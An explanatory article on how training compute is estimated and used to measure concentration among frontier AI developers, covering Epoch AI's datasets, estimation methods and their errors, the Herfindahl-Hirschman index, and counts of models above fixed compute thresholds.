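# Training compute shares as a measure of concentration at the AI capability frontier

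## What do training compute and concentration mean here?

Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. A current model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and training repeatedly calculates adjustments to them until the model does well on some body of data. Training the largest models requires thousands of specialised chips working together in data centres, which few organisations can afford. Researchers and governments who want to know how many actors can build the most capable AI systems therefore often start by asking who has the compute. In economics, concentration means that a small number of firms hold most of a market, and the term is now also used for AI.

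Both terms have several meanings. People use "compute" for the chips a company owns, the chips it rents, the arithmetic used to produce one model, or everything a laboratory spends on research. A company's rank can depend on which of these is measured.

### Operations, training and inference

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating point operation, which is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication, on numbers that can have a fractional part. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, define training compute as the total number of operations a computer performs to train a model. Engineers measure a chip's speed, by contrast, in FLOP per second. Heim and Koessler illustrate the difference with Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second in one common number format. At that speed, a single A100 performs about 1.9 × 10^20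 FLOP in a week.

Real training runs are slower because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. A large run typically reaches 30 to 50 percent of top speed, according to a rule of thumb in *Estimation*, a methods guide from the research nonprofit Epoch AI. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. At 40 percent of top speed, one A100 would need about 2,500 years to perform 10^25 FLOP.

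Developers train a language model in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of data, much of it text from the internet. Post-training then prepares the model for use. It includes fine-tuning on smaller sets of chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely.

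Training compute is best understood as all the operations in the training that produced a given model, whatever the stage. When Heim and Koessler wrote, fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much compute as pretraining, and they advised regulators to count pretraining alone. That figure is out of date because developers have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning, and a count of pretraining alone would miss a good part of the total. Published figures do not always include every stage. Epoch AI, for example, records fine-tuning compute in a separate column of its database, so anyone comparing two models has to check what each number covers.

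Inference is running a finished model, for instance when a chatbot answers a question. It needs much the same chips as training, and a company with many users needs a lot of them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that inference took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. The distinction is somewhat less clear in reinforcement learning, because the model has to produce attempts, which is inference, before they can be scored. Those operations still count as training compute because they go into making the model.

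The final training run is the one that produces a released model. Before it starts, developers have usually run smaller experiments, generated synthetic data and trained models they will never release. R&D compute includes all of this work as well as the final runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which only about a tenth went to the final runs of released models. For MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their R&D spending when they went public, the estimated shares are 23 and 12 percent respectively. Final runs probably make up a larger share of computing operations than of spending, because experiments tend to keep chips less busy. Even so, a model's training compute leaves out most of what its developer spent on learning how to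 build it. A rival that learns from that work may not have to spend as much.

### Why compute became the yardstick

Compute is one of three technical inputs to AI, along with data and algorithms. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes data and algorithms as easy to share and therefore hard to control. They are also hard to count; algorithm quality has no natural unit. Chips are physical objects housed in large buildings that draw a lot of power, and anyone who knows the type and number of chips and how many hours they ran can estimate how many operations they performed. Heim and Koessler add that a developer can estimate training compute before a run begins, when there is no model to test, and that a cloud provider can confirm the figure without revealing the developer's secrets.

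Compute is also expensive. In September 2025 Epoch AI estimated that spending on large training runs was growing 2.4-fold a year and that the most advanced models cost hundreds of millions of dollars each. A whole company's compute bill is far larger. Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure was almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. An organisation that cannot raise such sums cannot train at that scale, however good its people are, so compute figures give some indication of how many competitors there can be.

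Training compute has predicted model performance. Researchers have found regularities, known as scaling laws, that connect a model's training compute with its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts data. Models with lower loss tend to do better on tests of ability. Compute predicts performance best within one family of models, where a developer applies the same methods at several sizes. The relationship is weaker between families, though Epoch AI still finds a correlation. It is weaker partly because families differ in algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much capability a given amount of training compute produces. This efficiency rises as methods improve.

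The case for compute as a measure of who leads depends mostly on this predictive power. If compute stopped tracking capability, operations would still be easy to count and would still cost money, but we could infer little from the count about who has the best model. Heim and Koessler call training compute "an imperfect proxy for risk" and want regulators to use it as a first filter, to pick out models for closer inspection.

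### Three questions about concentration

People who call AI "concentrated" may mean that only a few companies have trained a leading model, that only a few could train one, or that a few make most AI sales. The companies may differ in each case.

Much of the public evidence on all three comes from Epoch AI. According to its own history in *Making sense of AI*, it began in 2021 as a group of volunteers collecting data on machine learning models, who founded the nonprofit after the success of their 2022 paper on trends in training compute. Donors fund most of its work. The largest is the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, which gave $22.7 million in October 2026. Epoch AI's *Funders* also lists work with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and the EU's AI Office, and discloses that Epoch AI invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks. Epoch AI therefore has ties to the companies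 it measures, but it publishes its datasets and methods so that outsiders can check them, and it does not recommend policies.

Epoch AI's AI Models dataset can help identify who has trained a leading model. It covers more than 3,500 models going back to 1950, with estimates of training compute where there is enough information. In the dataset, a "frontier model" is any model that ranked in the top ten by training compute when it came out. This label can mislead, because a frontier developer more usually means an organisation whose best model is among the most capable at the time, and the models trained with the most compute are not necessarily the most capable. The dataset also cannot include models that laboratories have not disclosed.

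Whether a company could train a leading model depends on its chips, money, and skilled people. Epoch AI's dataset *AI Chip Owners* estimates how many of the world's AI chips each major company holds. Having a very large number of chips is evidently not enough. Amazon and Microsoft are among the largest holders and have their own AI laboratories, but Epoch AI judged in early 2026 that those laboratories appeared much less advanced than Google's and Meta's.

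Epoch AI's *AI companies* dataset tracks sales, funding, staff, users and compute spending at developers near the frontier, using company statements and press reports. Sales can be far more unevenly distributed than ability. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that China's six leading AI firms earned about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. That same month, it found that a model from one Chinese firm, Z.ai, was only six or seven months behind the best closed models on tests of cybersecurity skill. Companies can also sell AI they did not train, as the big cloud companies do with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

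### Owning, renting and using chips

What a developer could train depends on the chips it can use, which it often does not own. To add up different kinds of chips, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's top speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. This measures capacity, which is closer to a speed than to a total number of operations. Epoch AI points out that a laboratory with a million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at the same time. It could also use all the chips for one much larger run, or for serving customers.

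OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, and rented chips are counted under the cloud company in the ownership dataset. A fourth dataset, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), instead estimates how much compute five American developers use for research, training and inference combined. The five are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. The dataset did not include Chinese laboratories when it launched in September 2026.

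Unlike OpenAI, Google DeepMind has a parent company that owns more AI compute than any other firm. But about half of that compute goes to Google Cloud, largely for outside customers, and some goes to recommender systems and other internal uses. Epoch AI's best guess, in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), is that DeepMind uses slightly under half of Google's total.

A single deal can also change who uses compute without changing who owns it. In the spring of 2026 xAI, by then part of SpaceX, agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, its Memphis data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic. In a table of users, the deal moves an entire data centre from one frontier developer to a competitor. Some compute is hard to assign to anyone. When Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, OpenAI receives some of the revenue but does not control the machines.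 Epoch AI estimates that including this compute might raise OpenAI's total by about a quarter.

### Measuring concentration

The simplest measure of concentration is the number of firms, but it ignores their size. The combined share of the largest few firms is a better measure because it takes size into account. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024. But their combined share would be the same whether the five owned equal amounts or one of them owned 60 percent of the world's total.

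The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) avoids this problem. It is the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage shares, as in the worked example in the US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*. The index is close to zero for a market of many small firms and reaches 10,000 for a single firm. Squaring gives large firms extra weight. US officials defended this weighting in an older edition of their merger guidelines, under *Concentration and Market Shares*, arguing that large firms matter more in competition.

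In a hypothetical market of four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, the squared shares are 1,600, 900, 400 and 100, which sum to an HHI of 3,000.

An HHI such as 3,000 is easier to interpret when converted into an effective number of developers, which is 10,000 divided by the HHI. The formula comes from the case of equal firms. If there are *n* of them, each has a share of 100/*n* percent, and the squared shares add up to 10,000/*n*. Dividing 10,000 by that sum gives *n*. The invented market has four firms, but it is as concentrated as a market with about 3.3 equal firms.

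The choice of total can matter more than anything else in calculating shares. If the same four firms make up only half of a larger market, and many tiny firms make up the rest, the four firms' shares drop to 20, 15, 10 and 5 percent. The HHI drops to about 750 and the effective number rises above 13, even though the four firms haven't changed. This matters for AI compute because Epoch AI thinks that the five developers with the most compute together had less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. Measuring their shares against their combined compute would give very different indices from measuring them against the world's supply.

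For reference, US merger policy treats a market with an HHI above 1,800 as highly concentrated, which corresponds to an effective number below about 5.6. This threshold appears in the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the merger guidelines that the department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued in December 2023. It dates from 1982; the agencies raised it in 2010 and restored it in 2023. Ferguson, as chairman of the FTC, told staff in February 2025 that the 2023 guidelines were in effect, and the US chapter of Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026) described them in July 2026 as continuing to shape merger review.

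The line has no legal force for compute. The agencies drew it for shares of the products that firms sell in a defined market, and they use it to support a presumption against mergers that add more than 100 points to the index. They can instead count the significant competitors when a wide gap separates those from smaller rivals or when shares are hard to measure. Shares of AI compute are hard to measure. Epoch AI's central estimates for OpenAI and Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 each lie well inside the other's margin of error.

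## How is the training compute of a model estimated?

Some developers disclose how much compute they used to train a model. Inflection AI, an American start-up, announced in November 2023 that it had trained its Inflection-2 model with about 10^25 FLOP. Most developers publish no such figure. According to Epoch AI's *Records*, the guide to the fields of the AI Models dataset, 1,429 of the dataset's 3,731 models (38 percent) have a value for training compute, and many of those values are estimates. The estimation method depends on what the developer has disclosed, and the estimates are rougher when the developer has disclosed less.

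### Counting the operations

The most reliable method is to count the arithmetic. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model uses each of its parameters in about one multiplication and one addition, so a forward pass takes about 2 FLOP per parameter. Training then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, and this backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward one. The total is 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

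training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is therefore 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the figure in Meta's paper. In a "mixture of experts" model, each token passes through only some of the parameters. Epoch AI counts only these active parameters, since counting all of them would make the estimate far too high.

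The formula's accuracy depends on the parameter and token counts used. *Compute-intensive models*, a table of Epoch AI's largest entries with notes on each, traces the 500 billion parameters for ByteDance's Doubao-pro to an online post, and the 8.35 trillion tokens to a report that ByteDance had 500 terabytes of data and used about a tenth of it. These inputs give 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the notes describe both as speculative. Yet Epoch AI labels the same figure "High-precision" in its separate list of 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, which dates from around mid-2025. That list also includes Saudi Aramco's Metabrain at about 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, only 5 percent above the threshold, based on the assumption that the "seven trillion data points" in a news report were tokens.

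A count based on pretraining tokens also misses post-training, and few developers publish how many tokens that stage used. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* lists synthetic data and distillation among the other work that compute rules often fail to count. In distillation, a model learns from the outputs of another, often larger, model, whose training compute isn't included in the new model's total.

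### Chips, time and money

If the parameters or tokens are unknown, the hardware may not be. The second formula is:

training compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach in practice, and developers rarely report it. Epoch AI's dataset has a value for 63 models, or 2 percent of the total. In *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues set out both formulas and suggested assuming 30 percent utilisation for large language models, though they said they were unsure of the best figure. Nvidia reported 41 to 42 percent for its Nemotron-4 340B, so assuming 30 percent would have underestimated the model's training compute by more than a quarter. The estimate also depends on the number format, because chips run faster in less precise formats. Epoch AI notes that its estimate for MedBERT,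 a medical model, could change fourfold depending on the format, which is unknown.

This is why Epoch AI prefers counting operations when it has the choice. For a few models it can also estimate compute from hardware time. Meta reported that Llama 3.1 70B took 7 million H100 hours, which at 40 percent utilisation comes to just under 10^25 FLOP. Counting operations gives 6 × 70 billion parameters × 15 trillion tokens, or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI took the geometric mean, 7.9 × 10^24. The two estimates differ by a factor of 1.6 even though Llama is among the best documented large models. For the older Llama 2 70B, the two methods agree to within 10 percent.

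Hardware estimates for closed models often rely on statements by the developer. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3, 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, draws on how long xAI ran a cluster of 100,000 H100s and on xAI's statement that Grok-3 took around 15 times as much compute as Grok-2. This is fairly good evidence because the two sources are partly independent and neither depends on how well the model performs.

The third method estimates compute from the cost of a training run. Dividing that cost by the hourly price of a chip gives chip-hours, which the hardware formula converts to compute. Press reports put the cost of Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral AI, at under €20 million. At €1.90 per H100-hour, €20 million buys about 10.5 million hours. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, so at 30 percent utilisation the result is 1.12 × 10^25 FLOP. Every input is uncertain. The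 reported cost was an upper limit, and with the other assumptions unchanged, a cost of €17.8 million would have put the model at the 10^25 FLOP threshold. The hourly price was a guess based on one cloud provider's rates. When Epoch AI converted between compute and spending for its study of research budgets, it allowed prices from $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. That range alone changes the estimate by a factor of two, and utilisation adds further uncertainty.

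Vaguer statements about cost lead to wider ranges of estimated compute. Anthropic indicated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars", and Epoch AI used this to derive a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. The recorded value, 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, is close to the geometric mean of the two ends of that range.

### Reading compute off benchmark scores

For many closed models none of this information is available, so Epoch AI infers compute from their scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests. It calls this imputation. The method works because scores tend to rise with training compute along an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also describes. Scores are near the bottom for models with little compute, rise quickly over a middle range of compute, and level off as they approach 100 percent.

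Epoch AI first collects scores on several benchmarks, both for models whose compute it knows and for those it wants to estimate. For each benchmark it fits a sigmoid to the models with known compute. A simple version of such a curve is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(log₁₀C − d)))

where C is training compute, d is the value of log₁₀C at which a model scores 50 percent, and a is the steepness. Once the fit has fixed a and d, the equation can be turned round to give compute from a score:

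log₁₀C = d + (1/a) × ln(score / (1 − score))

Each benchmark gives its own answer for the unknown model, and Epoch AI takes the median.

Scores near the ceiling carry much less information than scores in the middle. On an invented benchmark with a = 2 and d = 24, a rise from 50 to 52 percent raises the compute estimate by about 10 percent, but a rise from 95 to 97 percent raises it by about 85 percent, from 3.0 × 10^25 to 5.5 × 10^25. Using the median of many benchmarks helps, as long as the model does not score near the ceiling on most of them.

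Algorithmic efficiency is harder to account for, because a newer model can match an older one's score with less compute, so a curve fitted to old models would overstate what the new one used. Epoch AI therefore fitted its curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. That suited the models of 2024, but Epoch declined to impute a figure for Google's later Gemini 2.0 Pro because the result would probably have been too high. It also leaves out reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because part of their score comes from the extra computation they do while answering.

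### How large the errors are

Epoch AI tested imputation on models with known compute. It held out one model at a time, fitted the curves to the rest, estimated the held-out model's compute from its scores, and compared the estimate with the known value.

| Held-out model | Known compute (FLOP) | Estimate from scores (FLOP) | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 |
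| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 1.5 |

It also held out the whole Llama 3 family at once, which gave errors of a factor of 2.1, 3.2 and 1.2 for three model sizes. The mean error over all seven estimates was a factor of 2.2, with a 90 percent interval from 1.1 to 5.0. Seven estimates are very few, and two of them are for the same model.

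Errors in imputation can put a model on the wrong side of a compute threshold. Imputing from scores puts Qwen-2.5 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, above a threshold of 10^25, but the parameter and token counts that Alibaba published give 7.9 × 10^24. If an estimate of 1.5 × 10^25 is off by the average factor of 2.2, the true figure is either 6.8 × 10^24 or 3.3 × 10^25. If it is off by up to a factor of five, the true figure could be anywhere from 3 × 10^24 to 7.5 × 10^25.

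The list of 33 gives Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro an imputed 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP each, which is also close to the 10^25 threshold. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at just under 4 × 10^25, would still be above the threshold if their estimates were too high by the average error, but not if they were too high by a factor of five.

Some of these errors cancel in a count of models above a threshold, because models wrongly placed above it offset those wrongly placed below. They cancel fully only if overestimates and underestimates are equally likely. In Epoch AI's test, five of the seven estimates were too high, and the estimate for DeepSeek-V2, whose developer is known for efficient methods, had the largest error.

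Epoch AI labels its records by their uncertainty. A "Confident" value should be right to within a factor of 3 either way, a "Likely" one to within 10 and a "Speculative" one to within about 30, each with 90 percent probability. A "Likely" estimate of 1.5 × 10^25 therefore has a 90 percent interval of 1.5 × 10^24 to 1.5 × 10^26. The label reflects the least certain of three values (compute, parameters and dataset size), so the compute may be better known than the label suggests. GPT-4, for example, is labeled "Speculative", but Epoch AI calculates a narrower 90 percent interval for its compute, from 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25. That interval starts below 10^25, so GPT-4 may not have reached that threshold, although it is the first model above it in the dataset.

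The list of 33 models uses its own labels, with nine entries marked "High-precision", 14 "Low-precision" and ten "Speculative". Eight of the speculative entries have no compute figure. OpenAI's video generator Sora is included because people preferred its output to that of Meta's Movie Gen, which used slightly under 10^25 FLOP, and because OpenAI has plenty of chips. Epoch AI names another 22 models that it believes fall below 10^25 FLOP but can't confidently rule out. Some have estimates whose uncertainty intervals include 10^25 FLOP, while others have no estimate but rank high on a leaderboard and come from a developer with the resources to train at that scale.

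### Which models enter the database

Any count of models also depends on which ones are eligible. Under the rules in Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model needs reliable documentation, must learn from data, and must actually have gone through training. Within the database, about 30 percent of models count as "notable". A model can qualify by

- having more than 5,000 citations (another of Epoch AI's pages puts this at 1,000);
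- costing more than $1 million to train, or 1 percent of the cost of the most expensive model to date if that is higher;
- having more than a million monthly users;
- being the best at some recognised task when it came out;
- having comparable historical importance, or otherwise being as notable in the judgement of Epoch AI's staff.

Under the cost rule, a model trained with nearly as much compute as the largest runs will nearly always qualify as notable if Epoch AI knows about it. The choice of list matters a great deal for models trained with less compute. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports at least 324 models that were probably trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, of which only 156 were notable.

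"Frontier" has a separate, narrower definition. By October 2026 Epoch AI had tightened it from the top ten models by training compute at release to the top five. The dataset marks 138 models as frontier. A model without a compute figure can't be ranked, so a leading closed model may be left out because its developer published nothing.

Different versions of one model normally count as one. For example, Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 once, because R1 is a reasoning model made by training V3 further. However, the main database has separate rows for some fine-tuned models, and their compute figures include the base model's training. Nvidia's version of Llama 3.1 70B is listed at the same 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP as Meta's original, although Nvidia added about 10^20 FLOP. Anyone who counts the rows above a compute threshold will therefore count some training runs twice.

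With closed models, it can be unclear whether two releases share a training run. The list of 33 counts GPT-4o, o1 and o3 as separate models, although according to the list, o1 and o3 probably build on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. If that model was GPT-4o, all three would count as one model under Epoch AI's own rule.

These estimates cover only models that the public knows about. Rahman, Owen and You (2024), in *Tracking large-scale AI models*, searched leaderboards, model repositories and news in 15 languages besides English, but wrote that they did not know how many unannounced models they had missed. A year later Epoch AI judged that the largest models at any given time were likely to be public, though often some time after training ended. That is plausible for models that companies mean to sell, but less so for a model that a laboratory keeps for its own research.

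### Compute inferred from capability

Much of the interest in training compute comes from its ability to predict capability, but imputed compute figures are not evidence of that ability. If a researcher plots benchmark scores against training compute, the models with imputed figures will lie close to a curve whatever compute they really used, because Epoch AI inferred their compute from their scores using such a curve. Measures of concentration have the same problem. If we infer from benchmark scores that the firms with the best models used the most compute, we learn nothing new about those firms by adding up their compute.

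For this reason, Epoch AI tells users to exclude imputed values from any analysis of benchmarks and compute, and the database has a field for the estimation method so that users can filter out these values. The other figures do not depend on benchmark scores. For example, the figure for Llama 3.1 405B comes from the parameter and token counts that Meta published, and the figure for Grok-3 comes from its training cluster and training time.

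This reply seems right for the dataset as a whole but weaker for the models at the top. Dropping the imputed entries from the list of 33 removes GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were among the most important models of their time. The remaining entries come disproportionately from companies that publish details, such as Meta and Nvidia. Performance also affects entries that are not pure imputations. The figure for Gemini 1.0 Ultra combines benchmark scores with guesses about hardware, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 is on the list partly because it outperformed GPT-4.5.

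The search for models had a similar bias. To find large models from lesser-known developers, Epoch AI looked for scores at least as good as those of the weakest model known to exceed 10^25 FLOP. A high-compute model that scored poorly would be easy to miss, and its absence would make compute look like a better predictor of scores than it is. Epoch AI also reviewed every recent release, regardless of its scores, from seven companies with enough hardware for such training runs, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, which reduces the bias.

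### Less disclosure since early 2025

Until early 2025, there was usually some evidence for estimating the training compute of closed models, though it was never good. xAI described its clusters, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's to train". For later models, there is often no comparable evidence. The list of 33 gives no compute figure for o3, GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, it gives 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI started from the figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was itself partly imputed, and reasoned that a larger and later model must have used more.

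The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, finds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training durations for several of their largest models. Outsiders can still estimate training compute, as the report notes, but those three numbers are the main inputs to the two best methods. Without them, estimators have to rely on cost rumours and test scores. The report also finds that American models use more compute than Chinese ones, but concedes that this "cannot be fully substantiated" for recent years because the American developers have not reported their figures.

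In September 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still that of xAI's Grok 4, which was released in July 2025 and used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run would have reached roughly 3 × 10^27 FLOP in the fourteen months after Grok 4's release. Either growth had slowed or a developer had trained a larger model without saying so, and there is too little public information to tell which.

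## How many developers have trained models above a compute threshold?

By mid-2025, 12 organisations had each trained at least one model using more than 10^25 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's list of 33 such models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic trained 19 of the 33.

### The twelve developers

| Developer | Models on the list | Largest model with a compute figure | Estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
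| OpenAI | 8 | GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 |
| Google DeepMind | 6 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10^25 |
| Anthropic | 5 | Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| xAI | 2 | Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 |
| Meta | 2 | Llama 4 Behemoth | 5.2 × 10^25 |
| Zhipu | 2 | GLM-4-Plus | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| Mistral AI | 2 | Mistral Large 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Inflection AI | 2 | Inflection-2 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| ByteDance | 1 | Doubao-pro | 2.5 × 10^25 |
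| Nvidia | 1 | Nemotron-4 340B | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| Huawei | 1 | Pangu Ultra | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Saudi Aramco | 1 | Metabrain | 1.1 × 10^25 |

American companies made 26 of the 33 models and Chinese companies made four. The split was more even at a lower threshold. When Rahman and colleagues surveyed known models above 10^23 FLOP in 2024, over half came from the United States and a quarter from China.

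The number of developers is more reliable than the number of models because the eight models without a compute figure all belong to OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which both have other models above the threshold. If o1 and o3 turned out to share GPT-4o's training run, the number of models would fall by two, but the number of developers would stay the same.

The number of developers depends heavily on the threshold. Among the 25 models with a compute figure, 12 developers have a model at or above 10^25 FLOP, eight at or above 2 × 10^25, five at or above 5 × 10^25, and two at or above 10^26. Doubling the threshold from 10^25 removes Nvidia, Huawei, Inflection and Aramco, yet estimates from benchmark scores are off by more than a factor of two on average. Nvidia and Huawei probably belong on the 10^25 list, since Epoch AI could count the operations for their models. Aramco's inclusion is much less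 certain because its estimate depends on how one reads a news report.

Inflection qualifies because it announced that it trained Inflection-2 with 10^25 FLOP. It also said that Inflection-2.5 used 40 percent of GPT-4's training compute, which would be only 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI assumed that Inflection-2.5 actually used at least 10^25 FLOP, since it outperformed Inflection-2 on a range of benchmarks.

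Other developers are near the threshold. Yi Lightning, from the Chinese start-up 01.AI, used slightly less than 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI could not rule out that Kling, a video generator from the Chinese company Kuaishou, exceeded that amount. A count of 11 or 14 developers would be about as defensible as 12.

Epoch AI lists only two models above 10^26 FLOP, xAI's Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4. It thinks Claude Opus 4 probably took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP, so that model may not have reached the threshold. xAI is therefore the only developer with a model clearly above it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cited estimates of two models above 10^26 FLOP in April 2025, a month before Claude Opus 4 came out. Of the models now listed, only Grok-3 had been released by then, so Epoch AI has apparently lowered its estimate for the other model counted in April.

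### Departures and missing figures since mid-2025

A developer that has trained a model above a fixed threshold stays in the count even if it stops training large models. The clearest example is Inflection, which released Inflection-2.5 in March 2024, lost its chief executive and most of its staff to Microsoft that same month, and has not been a frontier developer since. Mistral, Nvidia, Huawei and ByteDance each trained a model slightly above 10^25 FLOP in 2024 or early 2025, but this is weak evidence of their current position because the largest known run is 50 times that size.

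In a September 2026 summary, Epoch AI describes the five companies in its *AI Chip Users* dataset as the leading developers. The same five had a model at 5 × 10^25 FLOP or above on the 2025 list (xAI is now called SpaceXAI). The dataset covers only American companies, which makes the match less significant. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, is also still near the frontier, at least on the cybersecurity tests where it was six or seven months behind. With a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the list includes an oil company but has no models from DeepSeek or Alibaba, which are serious competitors with strong models.

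The list needs at least one addition, Grok 4, which brings the number of models above 10^26 to at least three, still from two developers. (If xAI built Grok 4 by training Grok-3 further, Epoch AI's usual rule would count them as one.)

It is much harder to say how many other models belong there. Anyone can filter Epoch AI's live database by training compute, and Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* charts a copy retrieved on November 26, 2026. A count from either can only be a minimum, because the models without compute estimates are mainly the ones that a count of frontier training runs is supposed to capture. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, reports that half of the notable models have no compute estimate, and that almost none of the past year's leading models have one. Bachler (2026), in *AI leaders say they want transparency*, adds that most of the existing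 figures are Epoch AI's estimates and few come from developers.

Ritchie points out that companies have to track training compute for regulatory reporting, and argues that they could publish the numbers immediately. For now, only the companies and a few regulators might know the current count. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 FLOP in the coming months. That would put the total well above 33, but it was a forecast and included no list of names.

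### Why a fixed threshold captures more models each year

Suppose concentration never changes, so that every year 12 models come out with training compute within a factor of ten of that year's largest, another 12 in the tenfold range below that, and so on. Suppose also that the largest run uses 10^26 FLOP in the first year and that this figure grows fivefold a year, about the rate Epoch AI estimates for frontier language models. The counts would then be as follows.

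| Year | Largest run (FLOP) | New models above 10^25 | All models so far above 10^25 | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^26 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 5 × 10^26 | 20 | 32 | 12 |
| 3 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 29 | 61 | 12 |
| 4 | 1.25 × 10^28 | 37 | 98 | 12 |

In the first year, the largest run uses ten times as much compute as the fixed threshold. By the fourth year, it uses more than a thousand times as much, so the threshold captures three tenfold ranges of compute instead of one. The total grows even faster because models are never removed from it. In this invented world, the count rises from 12 to 98 even though frontier AI has not opened up to many new developers.

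The example assumes an equal number of models in each tenfold range, which is roughly what Kumar and Manning found in Epoch AI's data for 2017 to 2023. They looked at how each year's training compute was spread over models of different sizes and fitted the curve

A(m) = m^k

where m is a model's size as a fraction of the year's largest, and A(m) is the share of the year's training compute that went to models of size m or less. The exponent k was between about 0.9 and 1.1. When k is 1, models up to a tenth of the largest size get a tenth of the compute, and models within a factor of ten of the largest get the other 90 percent. Each tenfold range then gets ten times as much compute as the range below it. Since its models are also about ten times as large, it has about the same number of them. (The data are thinner for small models, which often fail to qualify as notable, so the true number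 in the lower ranges is probably higher.)

A frontier-relative threshold moves up with the largest run, so the count in the last column of the table stays at 12. That count would change if the field became more or less concentrated, which makes it a better measure of concentration than a count above a fixed threshold. Kumar and Manning's historical figures show the same contrast. The number of notable models above 10^23 FLOP rose from 2 in 2020 to 54 in 2023. Over the same four years, the number of new models within a factor of ten of the largest went from 7 to 19 to 16 to 11.

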